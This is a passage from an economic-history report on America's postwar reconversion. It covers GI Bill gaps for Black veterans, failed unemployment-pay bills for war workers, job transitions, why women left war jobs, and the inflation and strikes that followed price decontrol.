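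Many enlisted men were interested in further education or training. In *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, Turner and Bound (2002) describe a 1944 Army survey. Before the government announced the GI Bill's benefits, 7 percent of enlisted men planned further education or training after the war. Afterward, 29 percent of white enlisted men and 43 percent of Black enlisted men said they were definitely interested.

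In the South, Black veterans had access to only about 100 colleges. In 1945 nearly half of these colleges had fewer than 250 students, and none offered an accredited engineering course. They had little money or space to expand, and they turned away an estimated 20,000 Black veterans. The 21 colleges in one survey rejected 55 percent of veteran applicants for lack of room, about twice the national rate. The Tuskegee Institute in Alabama had almost no housing for families, although about a quarter of its veterans were married.

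Local administration was a barrier to other training too. Georgia and Alabama together had about a dozen Black counselors to advise veterans, and Mississippi had none. At one point, 102,200 veterans were in on-the-job training in twelve southern states. Only 7,700 of them were Black, although about a third of the region's veterans were Black. Employers chose whom to train, so veterans could not use this federal benefit unless a local firm would hire them.

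Turner and Bound used the draft cohorts to measure the GI Bill's effect on college education. Black veterans born outside the South gained 0.3 to 0.4 years of college, and their graduation rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, at least as much as for white men. For Black veterans born in seven southern states, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. White southerners gained as much as other white men, so the program widened the gap in college education between Black and white southerners.

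Other results seem more favorable. In Collins and Zimran's data, Black veterans had gained more total schooling by 1950 than white veterans, and young Black veterans were 8 to 16 percentage points more likely than similar nonveterans to be in school. These results can be consistent with Turner and Bound's, because Turner and Bound counted only college. In a 1979 survey, 22 percent of Black veterans who had used the education benefit had studied at college level, compared with 44 percent of white veterans. Extra schooling below college level was still a gain, but a smaller one than veterans had been promised.

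In the same survey, among veterans who had ever bought a home, 43 percent of Black men and 44 percent of white men had used a veteran's loan. But only 66 percent of Black veterans had ever bought a home, compared with 89 percent of white veterans. These figures imply that about 28 percent of all Black veterans and 39 percent of all white veterans had used the loan benefit. Discrimination by lenders and sellers probably explains part of the gap, though Black veterans' lower incomes would have produced one too. The estimates are rough because the survey included only 328 Black veterans.

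### What war workers could claim

In a message to Congress on May 28, 1945 (Truman Library, 1945), Truman listed the measures already in place for business, farmers and veterans, and said the major remaining gap was the lack of adequate benefits for displaced war workers. He argued that the government had a moral obligation to these workers because it had asked them to stay in munitions jobs that would end with the war.

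Unemployment insurance was ten years old and run by the states. It covered only about 30 million of the 43 million workers outside farming. The main groups left out were government employees, merchant sailors, domestic servants and people in very small firms. In most states the maximum benefit was $15 to $18 a week, and in nearly a third of states benefits lasted no more than 16 weeks a year. The following table compares a veteran who had served for a year with a civilian who had worked in a war plant for a year.

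| | Veteran | Civilian war worker |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly unemployment pay | $20 | Usually up to $15 to $18 |
| Longest period of payment | 52 weeks | 14 to 26 weeks, depending on the state |
| Cash on leaving | $200 or $300 | No legal right |
| Claim to a previous job | Yes | No |
| Paid education or training | Up to two years | No federal right |
| Loan guarantee | Yes | No |

A civilian who received $18 a week for 16 weeks would collect $288, little more than a quarter of the veteran's maximum. The two might apply at the same office, because the Veterans' Administration handled its claims through state agencies and public employment offices.

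### The defeat of broader unemployment pay

The first serious attempt to help civilians was a bill that Senators James Murray and Harley Kilgore sponsored in the summer of 1944. Backed by the labor unions, it would have put unemployment pay entirely under federal control and paid up to $35 a week. Time's *The August Battle* reports that Senator Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia objected that some people would receive more when unemployed than when they worked. He also asked how the country could pay returned soldiers only $20 a week if war workers got $35.

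Walter George of Georgia, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, offered a narrower plan that kept the states in charge. In its report of August 3, *Amendments to Social Security Act* (1944), the committee expected his plan to deal with any unemployment that reconversion was likely to cause. The House would not accept even modest federal standards. Byrnes asked for at least $20 a week for 26 weeks in every state but failed to get it, according to the Washington columnist Thomas Stokes in *America at war!*. In another column, in *Election 1944*, Stokes reported that the House had overwhelmingly rejected higher payments and that Roosevelt had not defended the bill. The October act that created the OWMR gave the states only a guarantee that their unemployment funds would not run out.

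Truman tried again in 1945, asking for up to $25 a week, at least for workers with dependents, for 26 weeks, and for coverage of federal and maritime workers. George's Senate Finance Committee considered the proposal in September, after the mass layoffs had begun, and was much less confident than it had been a year earlier. Its report, *Emergency Unemployment Compensation* (1945), cites estimates of 3 to 8 million unemployed over the next 18 months, and the committee thought it unsafe to rely on a fast recovery.

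Under the committee's bill, the federal government would pay to extend benefits to about 26 weeks in any state that agreed, cover more than three million federal and maritime workers, and pay up to $200 toward moving home or to a new job. The committee capped the extension at 60 percent of what a worker could already claim from the state, so a person with 16 weeks of state benefits could receive another 9.6 weeks, or 25.6 in all.

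The committee removed the $25 payment. Supporters had argued that it would protect families and keep up spending. Opponents replied that nearly all the state legislatures had met that year and could judge local conditions. The full Senate also rejected the $25 payment but approved the 26 weeks, according to *Relief for Those Unemployed* (1945), a news report on Papers Past. Senators had meanwhile voted 56 to 23 to return the employment offices to the states within 90 days, as Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 71* records. The bill never became law.

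### Why Congress treated the two groups differently

Veterans had a case for help that few politicians wanted to oppose, because the government had compelled most of them to serve at low pay and at some risk to their lives. The American Legion, the organization of First World War veterans, expanded earlier proposals and campaigned for the expanded version. Of the 96 senators, 79 sponsored the Senate version of the GI Bill, and the Finance Committee approved it unanimously.

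Members of Congress also remembered that First World War veterans had campaigned for years for a cash bonus and that thousands had marched on Washington in 1932 to demand it. In *Providing Federal Government Aid for the Readjustment in Civilian Life* (1944), the Senate Finance Committee predicted that the new benefits would cost less than another bonus and make one unnecessary. It also argued that other countries' failure to bring soldiers back into civilian life after the last war had helped cause the current one. Congress added a clause to deduct GI Bill benefits from any bonus it might later approve.

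Even so, the Pittsburgh Press' *G.I. Bill faces delay* (1944) reports that John Rankin of Mississippi, who chaired the House committee on veterans, objected to the cost of the unemployment allowance and held up the bill. He lost that argument, but similar objections succeeded against the pay proposals for civilians.

Opponents of those proposals mostly argued that states had the right to run their own systems. That cannot fully explain their opposition, because Congress had just set a uniform national payment for veterans and had the same state agencies deliver it. Unlike that payment, which was a temporary reward for service, national rates for civilians might have become permanent. They would also have mattered most in low-wage states, especially in the South, where $20 or $25 a week could compete with wages. Southern Democrats such as George and Rankin held important committee posts, and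 this concern probably lay behind some of the states' rights arguments.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI would probably be in the same political position as the war workers, since they could not point to military service. Truman's argument that the government had asked people to take jobs that were bound to end would not apply to most of them either. In 1945 he also argued that unemployment pay would keep people spending and so prevent further layoffs. This did not persuade Congress, even though several million people were about to lose their jobs, and the pressure to act disappeared when unemployment stayed low.

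## How workers moved into peacetime jobs

Congress could drop its proposals for war workers because most of the people who lost jobs in 1945 either found another quickly or stopped looking. Fujita and colleagues use month-by-month job histories to give the most detailed account of which workers found jobs and which stopped looking. Government surveys from the time show that the transition was harder for some groups, particularly women who had worked in war plants.

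### The 1951 job histories

In January and February 1951 Gladys Palmer of the University of Pennsylvania, working with the Census Bureau, surveyed households in Philadelphia, New Haven, Chicago, St. Paul, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Interviewers took detailed work histories from 13,555 people aged 25 or over who had worked for at least a month in 1950. Researchers did not use the survey after the 1970s until the economic historian Claudia Goldin found some of the original record cards. She used the fronts, which gave each person's background and main jobs. Fujita and coauthors discovered that the backs listed every job and every period without work since at least 1940, with dates, employer, industry, occupation and reason for leaving. They had this information for 7,207 people, nearly all residents of Los Angeles, New Haven or Philadelphia, or women from Chicago.

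The survey's main weakness is that it left out anyone who had not worked in 1950. It misses, for example, women who lost shipyard jobs in 1945 and kept house from then on, and older men who never worked again. The histories therefore make the move to peacetime look easier than it was for the workforce as a whole. People were also recalling events up to 11 years old and probably forgot short jobs and short gaps between jobs. Even so, the timing of military discharges in the histories closely matches official estimates, and layoffs peak at the end of the war, as they do in factory records.

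### Why unemployment rose less than Okun's law implied

Under Okun's law, unemployment should have risen by 12 percentage points, about four times as much as it did. Arthur Okun, who proposed the rule in the 1960s, noted that it would fail if working hours, productivity or the share of adults in the labor force changed unusually. After the war, all three fell sharply.

Output is the product of four things:

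Output = labor force × share of it in work × hours per worker × output per hour

Fujita and colleagues report that the labor force, including the armed forces, shrank by about 10 percent between early 1945 and early 1946. The average working week fell from 47 hours in the first seven months of 1945 to 44 hours in 1946. These figures allow a rough calculation, in which output per hour is whatever is left over:

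| | Change | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force | −10 percent | 0.90 |
| Share of the labor force in work | −3 percent | 0.97 |
| Hours per worker | −6 percent | 0.94 |
| Output per hour | −7 percent | 0.93 |
| Output | −24 percent | 0.76 |

The figures cover slightly different periods, so the calculation is only a guide, but it shows how output could fall by a quarter while the share of the labor force in work hardly changed. With the shorter week alone, employers needed about 7 percent more people to get the same number of hours. Output per hour also fell, so they needed still more workers to produce the same amount.

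Fujita and coauthors estimated more formally how unemployment and output moved together in the 1940s. Between 1950 and 2019, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment typically went with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in output growth. In the 1940s, it went with a fall of 4.3 points. Changes in labor force participation account for 1.0 point of the difference, productivity for 0.9 and hours for 0.8, while population and measurement error offset 0.3. Withdrawal from the labor force was therefore the largest single cause, but it accounted for less than half of the difference. The estimate covers the whole decade, including the wartime build-up, so it does not isolate what happened in 1945 and 1946. Even at the 1940s ratio, a 24 percent fall in output would have raised unemployment by 5 to 6 points.

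The rule failed in the opposite direction during the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment rose by more than the fall in output implied. Most of the people who lost their jobs had worked in low-wage services, so average output per hour went up.

### Men who stopped looking for work

The whole postwar fall in men's labor force participation came from veterans temporarily taking time off or going to school. In January 1946 only 75 percent of veterans were in the labor force, and almost 20 percent of all veterans said they were taking a vacation before looking for work. The government's rush to get them home by Christmas probably encouraged this.

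Among men aged 20 to 24, the share in school rose from 8 percent in April 1940 to 22 percent in October 1946, and 91 percent of those students were veterans, many of them drawing GI Bill benefits. The rise is more than enough to explain why this age group's labor force participation was still nine points below its prewar level in March 1947. Participation among men over 25 had almost returned to normal by then.

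About 14 percent of veterans in the labor force were unemployed in the first months of 1946, more than three times the national rate. By the end of the year, their rate had fallen to 6 or 7 percent.

### From one job to the next

Most people who left a job in 1945 or 1946 went straight to another employer. The job histories show where people went, in percent:

| Reason for leaving | New employer | Unemployment | Out of the labor force |
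|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 71.9 | 5.1 | 23.0 |
| Layoff | 70.7 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Military discharge | 63.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |

A surprisingly high share of the people laid off in 1945 and 1946 moved directly to a new employer, but the share was exactly the same in 1947 and 1948. Among the rest, more left the labor force than looked for work in 1945 and 1946, while more looked for work in 1947 and 1948. People who became unemployed in 1945 and 1946 did not stay unemployed noticeably longer than those who had lost jobs earlier in the decade.

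Some of the direct moves probably involved a gap of a few weeks that people no longer remembered in 1951. The sample included only people who had worked in 1950, so the histories leave out those who fared worst after a layoff.

Workers who lost their jobs around the end of the war often found new ones in a different industry. Fujita and coauthors followed 290 people laid off in this period. A year before the layoff, 64 percent worked in durable-goods manufacturing, which included aircraft, ships and vehicles. A year after it, 24 percent did. The share in trade rose from 7 to 25 percent, and the share in factories making nondurables such as food and clothing rose from 7 to 22 percent. About 86 percent had a job a year after the layoff, and roughly four in five of those were in a different industry. The industry categories are narrow, so a move from a bomber plant to a car plant counts as a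 switch.

The mix changed little over the next two years, which suggests that most of the movement was over by the end of 1946. The shift was just as fast nationally. Manufacturing's share of jobs outside farming rose from 33 percent in 1939 to 43 percent in 1944, then fell to 36 percent by 1946.

### War workers in the first winter

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found much worse outcomes when it contacted war workers within months of the surrender. It had first interviewed them in the spring of 1945, and it contacted them again between December and February (Weinberg 1946, *Workers' Experiences During First Phase of Reconversion*). Of 1,998 people who had worked in aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding, 24 percent were unemployed. Another 11 percent had stopped looking for work or joined the armed forces, with most of the men in this group doing the latter. Only 15 percent still had the same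 employer. Among 1,591 workers in other industries, such as printing, textiles and steel, about 5 percent were unemployed and 75 percent had the same employer.

Unemployment among war workers varied widely by town. In Mobile, Alabama, which had depended on war industry, 34 percent of the shipyard workers were looking for a job. In Tacoma, Washington, where many still worked at the shipyard, 13 percent were. Age also mattered, with a third of war workers aged 45 or over unemployed, compared with a fifth of younger ones.

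Many war workers had moved to take their jobs, and 27 percent moved again after the spring of 1945. Fewer than half of those who moved again went back to the state where they had lived in January 1941. About 14 percent of war workers had given agriculture as their usual industry, but only 4 percent of those with jobs were working in it that winter. Some may have gone back to farming for the spring planting, after the survey ended.

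These results are more consistent with the job histories than they seem. The bureau chose plants that the end of the war would hit hard, and it contacted people only a few months after the main layoffs, when many employers had not finished converting. By the following autumn, most of those who still wanted work had presumably found it. But the bureau's survey also reached people whom the 1951 survey excluded by design, and it is the better guide to the first few months, when a displaced war worker would have needed help most.

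### Occupations and pay after the war

Because the 1951 survey did not collect data on what people had earned in each job, Fujita and coauthors scored each occupation by its median income in 1950 and tracked how people's scores changed as they moved between jobs.

One study followed 1,344 veterans from a year before their service until three years after it. Within eight months of discharge, their average occupational score had passed its prewar level, and it kept rising, even though most had changed employer. Many were young men who would have moved up anyway, and the score rose little further among those over 30 in 1945. Few veterans had to start again at the bottom, but the study had no comparison group for them, so it cannot show how much higher they might have climbed without the war.

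To study war workers, Fujita and coauthors compared 306 people laid off between January and August 1945 with 3,907 who kept working and had no layoff in those years. The laid-off group's average occupational score dropped sharply at the layoff, mainly because people without a job counted as zero. It then recovered gradually but had not passed its earlier level after four years. Studies of displaced workers in later decades, who lost jobs because the work itself had ended, find much larger and longer-lasting losses. But those studies measure actual earnings, and the scores don't capture losses from shorter hours or lower pay within the same occupation.

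Another, more reliable difference from later layoffs is that the scores in 1945 kept rising until the layoff, whereas displaced workers in modern studies usually begin to lose earnings beforehand, as their employer declines. Fujita and coauthors conclude that the war had temporarily lifted people into better jobs than they would have had in peacetime, and that the layoffs returned them to roughly their peacetime level. They counted layoffs only until August 1945, so they missed many of the people war plants laid off in the month after Japan's surrender.

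Weinberg's pay figures partly support this reading. War workers who had a job in both surveys earned an average of $66.70 a week in the spring of 1945 and $46.01 the following winter, a fall of 31 percent. Those who stayed in the same plant lost 26 percent, so shorter hours and less overtime caused much of the loss. Propeller makers in St. Paul did worse because their hourly pay also fell, from $1.26 to $0.87.

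These workers earned 27 percent more in dollars than in 1941, but prices and taxes had risen so much that men in only two of the ten war-industry groups could buy more with their weekly pay than before the war. This is roughly what one would expect if the boom had raised their pay only temporarily. It was still a painful cut for families used to wartime pay.

### Why women left paid work

Scholars disagree about whether women left their wartime jobs willingly or because employers pushed them out. The common view after the war was that most had been glad to go home. In 1974 Tobias and Anderson argued instead that management and unions had favored men, and that women had lost jobs under rules giving preference to veterans. In 1991 Goldin, using the fronts of the 1951 survey cards, found that war work had surprisingly little lasting effect on women's employment. Her finding is consistent with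 either view, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

Fujita and coauthors mainly support the older view. The 1951 job histories leave out women who never went back to work, so they used a Census Bureau survey from March 1951 instead. About 20 million women had worked at some point during the war, and 4.2 million of them did not work afterward. Of those 4.2 million, 50 percent gave family responsibilities as the reason, 18 percent said their family did not want them to work, and only 4 percent said they had been laid off or could not find suitable work.

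The pattern by age fits this account. Women aged 20 to 44, the group most likely to have young children, had returned to their 1940 labor force participation rate by March 1946, while the rate for women aged 45 to 64 was still five percentage points above its 1940 level. Marriage had also become more common. Women's unemployment rate was between 3 and 4 percent, compared with 5 percent for men, so Fujita and coauthors think it unlikely that women stopped looking for work because they could not find jobs.

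The 1951 answers are limited, however, because they came more than five years after the event and a woman might have had several reasons for staying home. Someone who lost a good factory job and was then offered another at half the pay could truthfully say that she stayed home for her family. A woman whose family did not want her to work may not have had much choice.

The bureau's survey of war workers gives stronger evidence that many women wanted to keep working. That winter, 34 percent of the women from war plants had a job, 37 percent were looking for work and 28 percent had left the labor force. Among those still in the labor force, 52 percent of the women were unemployed, compared with 21 percent of the men. Women had been hired later and so had less seniority, and the share of men still working for their wartime employer was three times the share of women. Fujita and coauthors cite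 the same survey's finding that 91 percent of women in nonwar industries still had jobs. They add that only 16 percent of employed women worked in industries devoted entirely to war production in March 1944.

Employers' hiring rules made it harder to find work. In October 1945 the United States Employment Service and the Bureau of Employment Security studied people claiming unemployment pay in Atlanta, Trenton and Columbus. Women made up 60 to 77 percent of claimants, but 60 to 81 percent of the vacancies in the public employment offices were for men only. A woman who took one of the available jobs would have earned about half her previous wage. The employment service also reported that aircraft plants were giving nearly all new openings to veterans. Across all industries, women's share of the jobs the service filled fell from 38 percent in mid-1944 to 28 percent at the end of 1945.

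Kossoudji and Dresser (1992), in *Working Class Rosies*, used Ford employee records to separate women who quit from those who were laid off. They found that housewives, older women and Black women were more likely to be laid off, and argued that these women had the fewest other opportunities. If housewives had been eager to go home, more of them would probably have quit.

Fujita and coauthors offer an explanation based on the rules for unemployment pay. Workers who were laid off could draw it, but those who quit to leave the labor force could not. A woman who planned to stop working had a reason to wait to be laid off, while one who wanted to keep working had a reason to leave early for a civilian job. This could also explain why so many claimants were women. It cannot easily explain why most vacancies were closed to women, and it does little to account for those who told the bureau's interviewers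 they were looking for work.

The two sides are largely describing different women. Marriage and family were probably the main reasons women left the workforce overall, and most working women had never worked in a war plant. For those who lost war jobs, the shortage of comparable work was a serious obstacle, and some must have given up looking. The unemployment rate doesn't show how many women left by choice and how many gave up, because it excludes anyone who isn't looking for work.

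### Black war workers

There is much less evidence on Black workers. The job histories include several hundred Black workers, but Fujita and coauthors report moves between jobs for all races together. The bureau's survey of war workers included only 179, and Weinberg warned that their experience could not be considered typical.

Within that small group, Black men did about as well as white men at finding work. In the winter of 1945–46, 81 percent of them had a job, compared with 74 percent of white men, partly because fewer had left the labor force. Black men's weekly pay had also risen by 26 percent since 1941, about the same as for all war workers. But it had started much lower, and they still earned an average of $37.77 a week, compared with $49.43 for white men.

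Black women seem to have done worse. By 1944 two in five had a job, compared with almost one in three white women, according to the government study *Negro Women War Workers*. Fewer of them could therefore leave paid work after a layoff. Of the 40 Black women in the bureau's survey, 19 were looking for work that winter and 14 had a job. This sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with the finding from Ford that Black women were more likely to be laid off.

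The Fair Employment Practice Committee, which investigated job discrimination during the war, issued its *Final Report* in June 1946 and closed after Congress refused to make it permanent.

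## Private spending, price decontrol and inflation

Workers could change jobs quickly in 1946 because employers were creating so many new ones. The share of people aged 14 and over in civilian work was three percentage points higher in the second half of 1946 than in 1940, according to Fujita and colleagues, and it rose another two points by 1948.

Economists still disagree about where these jobs came from, and the answer affects what a later government can learn from the episode. Research by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Johannes Wieland on the United States since the 1980s, cited by Fujita and coauthors, found that large shifts of workers between industries raised local unemployment only during national recessions. If wartime shortages caused the 1946 boom, the reconversion laws might have worked much less well without those shortages.

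### How much private spending replaced

The figures in Sapir's review of the forecasts, in billions of dollars at annual rates, show how much of the lost government spending other buyers had replaced by early 1946.

| | First half of 1945 | First quarter of 1946 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 98.2 | 39.6 | −58.6 |
| Private capital formation | 5.1 | 23.1 | +18.0 |
| Consumer spending | 103.4 | 121.0 | +17.6 |
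| Output (GNP) | 206.6 | 183.7 | −22.9 |

Increases in consumer spending and private investment each offset about 30 percent of the government's spending cuts, though some of this reflected rising prices. Nothing offset the other 40 percent, so output fell.

The historian John Moser (2026), in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression*, gives consumer spending a smaller role. He estimates that it rose by about $14 billion from 1945 to 1946, which offset no more than 20 percent of the fall in government spending. Annual totals obscure the change because 1945 already included several months of peace, but even if the share were 30 percent, consumer spending alone could not have made up for the fall. A good explanation also has to include investment in houses, equipment and stocks of goods.

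Peacetime government does not explain much of the recovery. According to the Cato Institute's history of the New Deal and the recovery, all levels of government together took 16 to 19 percent of GDP just after the war, compared with 14 to 16 percent before it.

### Postponed purchases and wartime savings

The most common explanation, which Woytinsky had offered in advance, is pent-up demand for purchases postponed during the war, backed by wartime savings. In December 1946 the president's new Council of Economic Advisers predicted that this demand and these savings could produce "some years of great activity".

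Households cut their saving from 25.5 percent of after-tax income in 1944 to 9.5 percent in 1946 and 4.3 percent in 1947. A family with $3,000 a year after tax would spend $2,235 at the 1944 rate and $2,715 at the 1946 rate, an increase of 21 percent, and would still add to its savings.

The economic historian Robert Higgs objected that Americans never drew down their wartime savings. Moser repeats his figures, in which the public's cash and bank deposits rose from $151.1 billion in November 1945 to $168.5 billion at the end of 1947. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because money that one family spends from its bank account ends up in someone else's. The total could stay the same or grow even if many families were spending their savings. People with a year's wages in the bank might also feel free to spend nearly all of their current income.

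Savings probably did not directly pay for most postwar purchases. The Cato history cites a Federal Reserve study which found that families generally preferred to buy cars and appliances in 1946 out of income or with short-term borrowing rather than from savings. Consumption as a share of income also rose only to its prewar level, so households were returning to their normal habits. Prices rose by 20 percent in the year and a half after the war, which reduced the buying power of $150 billion in savings by about $25 billion.

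Another objection, which Moser quotes from the economists Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway, is that unemployment was low long before pent-up demand could have had any effect. They are right that few new cars or refrigerators were on sale in the winter of 1945–46. But the extra spending on food and clothing that Klein identified had already begun, and manufacturers had to hire people to make cars before they could sell any.

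Wartime savings were unusually large. The Cato history reports a comparison by Gillian Brunet and Sandile Hlatshwayo, who counted any saving above 7.5 percent of after-tax income as excess. Excess saving was 16.8 percent of income in the Second World War and 6.8 percent in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The investment model

Fujita and coauthors argue that the boom would have come even without the savings. They support this with a model of the economy that leaves out bank balances, price controls and any general shortage of demand. It has one household that represents everyone, one firm, and a government that has to fight a war. Capital includes homes, cars and appliances as well as factories and machines.

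Everything the firm produces has one of three uses:

Output = consumption + investment + government purchases

When the government takes far more output for the war, households have less left. They work longer hours and cut back mainly on investment, because they can keep using an old car or house for a few more years but cannot put off eating. The capital stock then falls below the level that population growth and better technology would normally bring. Once the government stops buying for the war, firms have spare capacity, and an extra house or machine is worth more than usual because the country is short of them. Investment jumps and stays high until the capital stock has caught up.

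The model's own rates give a rough size for this effect. In normal times its capital grows by about 1.24 percent a quarter, so if the stock stayed level from early 1942 to mid-1945, it would end up about 16 percent below its normal path. Capital in the model also wears out at 1.5 percent a quarter, and the country has to replace it while catching up. To close the gap in three years, it would have to invest about 40 percent more than normal throughout.

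The three economists fed the model actual figures for war spending, the size of the armed forces, government-owned plants and productivity. In the model, output and working hours rose about as much during the war as they did in reality. Investment slumped from 1942 and soared after 1945, as actual investment did, but consumption rose more after the war than it really had.

In the model, a family that postponed buying a car during the war still needs one afterward, but people don't make up for four years of missed services such as haircuts. Fujita and coauthors conclude that the recovery would have been much weaker if the war had crowded out only services and nondurable goods.

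The model shows that run-down capital could have produced a boom of this kind, but it does not rule out other causes. Its household learns in the spring of 1940 that war spending is coming and knows from then on how the war will go, which is far too much foresight by the paper's own account. Investment also responds much more strongly to the value of new capital than economists usually assume, with a setting of 20 where 1 is common, chosen to match how fast investment actually rose. And the household always works as many hours as it chooses, so the model has no unemployment. It can explain why firms wanted workers in 1946 but not why so few people were stuck between jobs.

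### Low interest rates and tax cuts

Cheap credit made it easier to build and buy. The interest rate on Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, stayed between 0.38 and 1.14 percent from the end of the war through 1948, while inflation averaged 8.5 percent. Borrowers therefore repaid less in real terms than they had borrowed. A veteran who took out a one-year loan of $1,000 at 4 percent, the GI Bill's maximum rate, owed $1,040 a year later. After 8.5 percent inflation, that bought only what $959 had bought when the loan began.

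Fujita and coauthors left interest rates out of their model and did not estimate the effect of rates. That effect may have been smaller than the figures suggest, because borrowers respond to the inflation they expect, and many people in 1945 expected prices to fall. Treasury bill rates had also been just as low during the war, so low rates alone cannot explain why spending took off in 1946, and they could only help once there were goods to buy.

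Tax cuts and larger payments to veterans helped household budgets. From the first half of 1945 to the year ending in June 1946, output fell by 8.4 percent before adjusting for prices, but by Sapir's figures households' after-tax income fell by only 2 percent. Companies gained from the repeal of the excess profits tax and a cut in the top rate of ordinary corporate tax. Their profits rose from $10 or $11 billion a year between 1941 and 1944 to $15.5 billion in 1946 and $22.7 billion in 1948. The tax cuts explain only part of this increase, because strong sales and rising prices would have raised profits anyway.

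### Business confidence

Higgs's own explanation is political. He argues that investors held back in the late 1930s because they feared the Roosevelt administration would interfere with their property and profits. The war then brought businessmen into the agencies that ran the economy and pushed out many of the officials they had feared. Moser, who argues much the same, counts more than ten thousand executives who volunteered for federal war agencies. Truman distrusted the remaining planners, whom he called "the long-haired boys". When the government dropped its controls, firms were confident enough to invest for the long term.

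Private investment recovered, rising from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946 and $46.0 billion in 1948. According to the Cato history, inflation-adjusted net fixed investment, which excludes inventories and the replacement of worn-out capital, never got much above 80 percent of its 1929 level before the war, but by 1947 it was more than twice that level. In a *Fortune* poll of May 1944, more than half of executives expected their companies to do better after the war than before it, and 8.5 percent expected them to do worse.

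The poll is ambiguous evidence for Higgs because it was taken while the government still controlled almost everything, and executives may have been expecting a lot of orders. By Moser's figures, total private investment had also reached $19.4 billion in 1941, when Roosevelt was still president.

Higgs's account helps explain a fact that the investment model handles badly. For most of the 1930s American firms did not even replace the capital they wore out, so by 1939 the country was already short of factories and equipment, but that shortage alone did not set off a boom. The difference in 1945 may have been trust in the government, as Higgs believed, but households also had jobs and savings that they had lacked in the Depression. The evidence does not separate these two explanations well.

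### Doubts about the wartime output figures

Higgs also argued that the 1946 slump in output was largely an illusion. Because government agencies set most wartime prices, nobody knows what a tank or a bomber was worth to consumers. If official figures overstated output during the war, part of the later fall was only a correction. Official real GDP fell by 20.6 percent from 1945 to 1946, but private output, which excludes government purchases, rose by 29.5 percent.

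In *1946*, a post on The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner points to another quirk in the statistics. Soldiers' pay counted toward GDP, but their hours did not count toward total hours worked. When they took civilian jobs, recorded hours rose while the government's contribution to output fell, so productivity seemed to collapse.

CEPR, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view in 2010, arguing that the downturn of 1945 and 1946 was real and far more severe than the Great Recession. It is right that the fall in government spending was huge. But families in 1946 could buy many things that they couldn't in 1944, so few of them would have thought they were living through a depression.

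If Higgs is right, it is less surprising that unemployment rose so little, because output fell by less than the official figures show. But just as many people needed new jobs. Military-related employment, including civilian war work, fell from 25.75 million to 3.23 million. However bombers are valued in the output figures, the workers who built them lost their wages and needed new employers when production stopped.

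### The end of wartime controls

The government had lifted most of its production controls by the time it closed the War Production Board in November 1945. It kept price controls for about a year longer because officials feared that demand would exceed supply until civilian production recovered.

Congress had set the price control law to expire on June 30, 1946, and passed a weak extension. Time reported that Truman's leaders in Congress called it a dud but advised him to sign it as the best they could get. Truman vetoed it and told the country in a radio address that it was "no price control bill at all". Controls lapsed on July 1, and a new law restored most of them on July 25.

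Prices rose sharply in those few weeks without controls. Between mid-June and mid-July consumer prices rose by almost 6 percent and food prices by 14 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumers' Prices in the United States 1942-48* (1949). Average prices for different kinds of meat rose by 25 to 45 percent.

The new law favored rapid decontrol. It exempted many farm products until at least August 21, and after that date officials could control only those in short supply. At the end of August they restored price ceilings on meat, which would have cut its price by more than 20 percent. Livestock producers kept their animals off the market, and most shoppers could not find meat. In an address on October 14, 1946, published by the Truman Library, President Truman complained that many businessmen were holding back goods and "gambling on the possibility of the release of price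 control", but he removed the ceilings on meat.

Later that month he decontrolled all other foods except sugar, syrups and rice. Meat reappeared at prices more than 50 percent above those of June. On November 9 he ended nearly all remaining price controls and all wage controls. Controls remained on rents, and on sugar until 1947.

The bureau's index of consumer prices in large cities rose as follows, in percent:

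| | All items | Food | Clothing | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1943 to June 1946 (controls) | 6.6 | 1.8 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| June 1946 to March 1947 (decontrol) | 17.3 | 30.2 | 17.2 | 0.5 |
| March 1947 to December 1948 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 |

Over the last two periods combined, prices rose about 29 percent in two and a half years. Rents barely moved under strict control, then rose almost 10 percent after Congress loosened the rules in 1947, which suggests that the controls held prices down. The bureau noted, however, that the rent index did not capture the fact that the housing shortage forced many families to rent or buy more expensive homes than they wanted.

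Decontrol caused only part of this inflation. During the war the government had paid food processors subsidies so that they could sell below cost. When it withdrew the subsidies, shoppers began to pay at the store what they had been paying through taxes. The end of the subsidies accounted for about half of the rise in beef and milk prices between June and December 1946, and more than half of the rise in flour prices. The rise from 1947 owed much to a poor corn crop, heavy foreign demand for American food and more expensive fuel.

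The bureau's index also missed part of the wartime inflation, because manufacturers had used poorer materials and dropped their cheapest lines, and some shops sold above the legal price. By 1945 the index was about five points too low. Most of that gap closed as quality improved after the war, so the index overstated the postwar rise. If the whole gap had closed during the nine months of decontrol, the true increase would have been about 13 percent instead of 17.

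### Strikes and real wages

During the war, the government had limited pay and most unions had promised not to strike. In August 1945 Truman let unions and employers bargain freely over wages, as long as any raises did not require higher prices. Unions wanted higher hourly rates to make up for lost overtime. Many employers refused to pay for this out of profits, so the policy left little room for a settlement.

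In 1945, 3,467,000 workers took part in 4,750 stoppages and lost 38 million days of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946). This was the most time lost since 1919, the year after the First World War. In 1946 the total was about three times as high, at 116 million days. In a statement of February 14, 1946 (Truman Library), Truman warned that the disputes threatened the economy "with almost complete paralysis". He changed the policy to let firms raise some prices to cover approved wage increases. This helped to end strikes but made the price ceilings harder to hold.

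Sumner reports that real hourly wages in manufacturing fell by nearly 10 percent between February 1945 and November 1946. He thinks this helped to keep unemployment low, because firms' prices rose faster than the wages they paid. The unemployment rate therefore does not show the loss to people who kept their jobs but whose wages bought less. But the sharpest price rises came after June 1946, when unemployment had already passed its peak. Inflation may have helped to sustain high employment in 1947 and 1948, but it was not the main reason the country got through the first winter after the war.

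### Fast or slow decontrol

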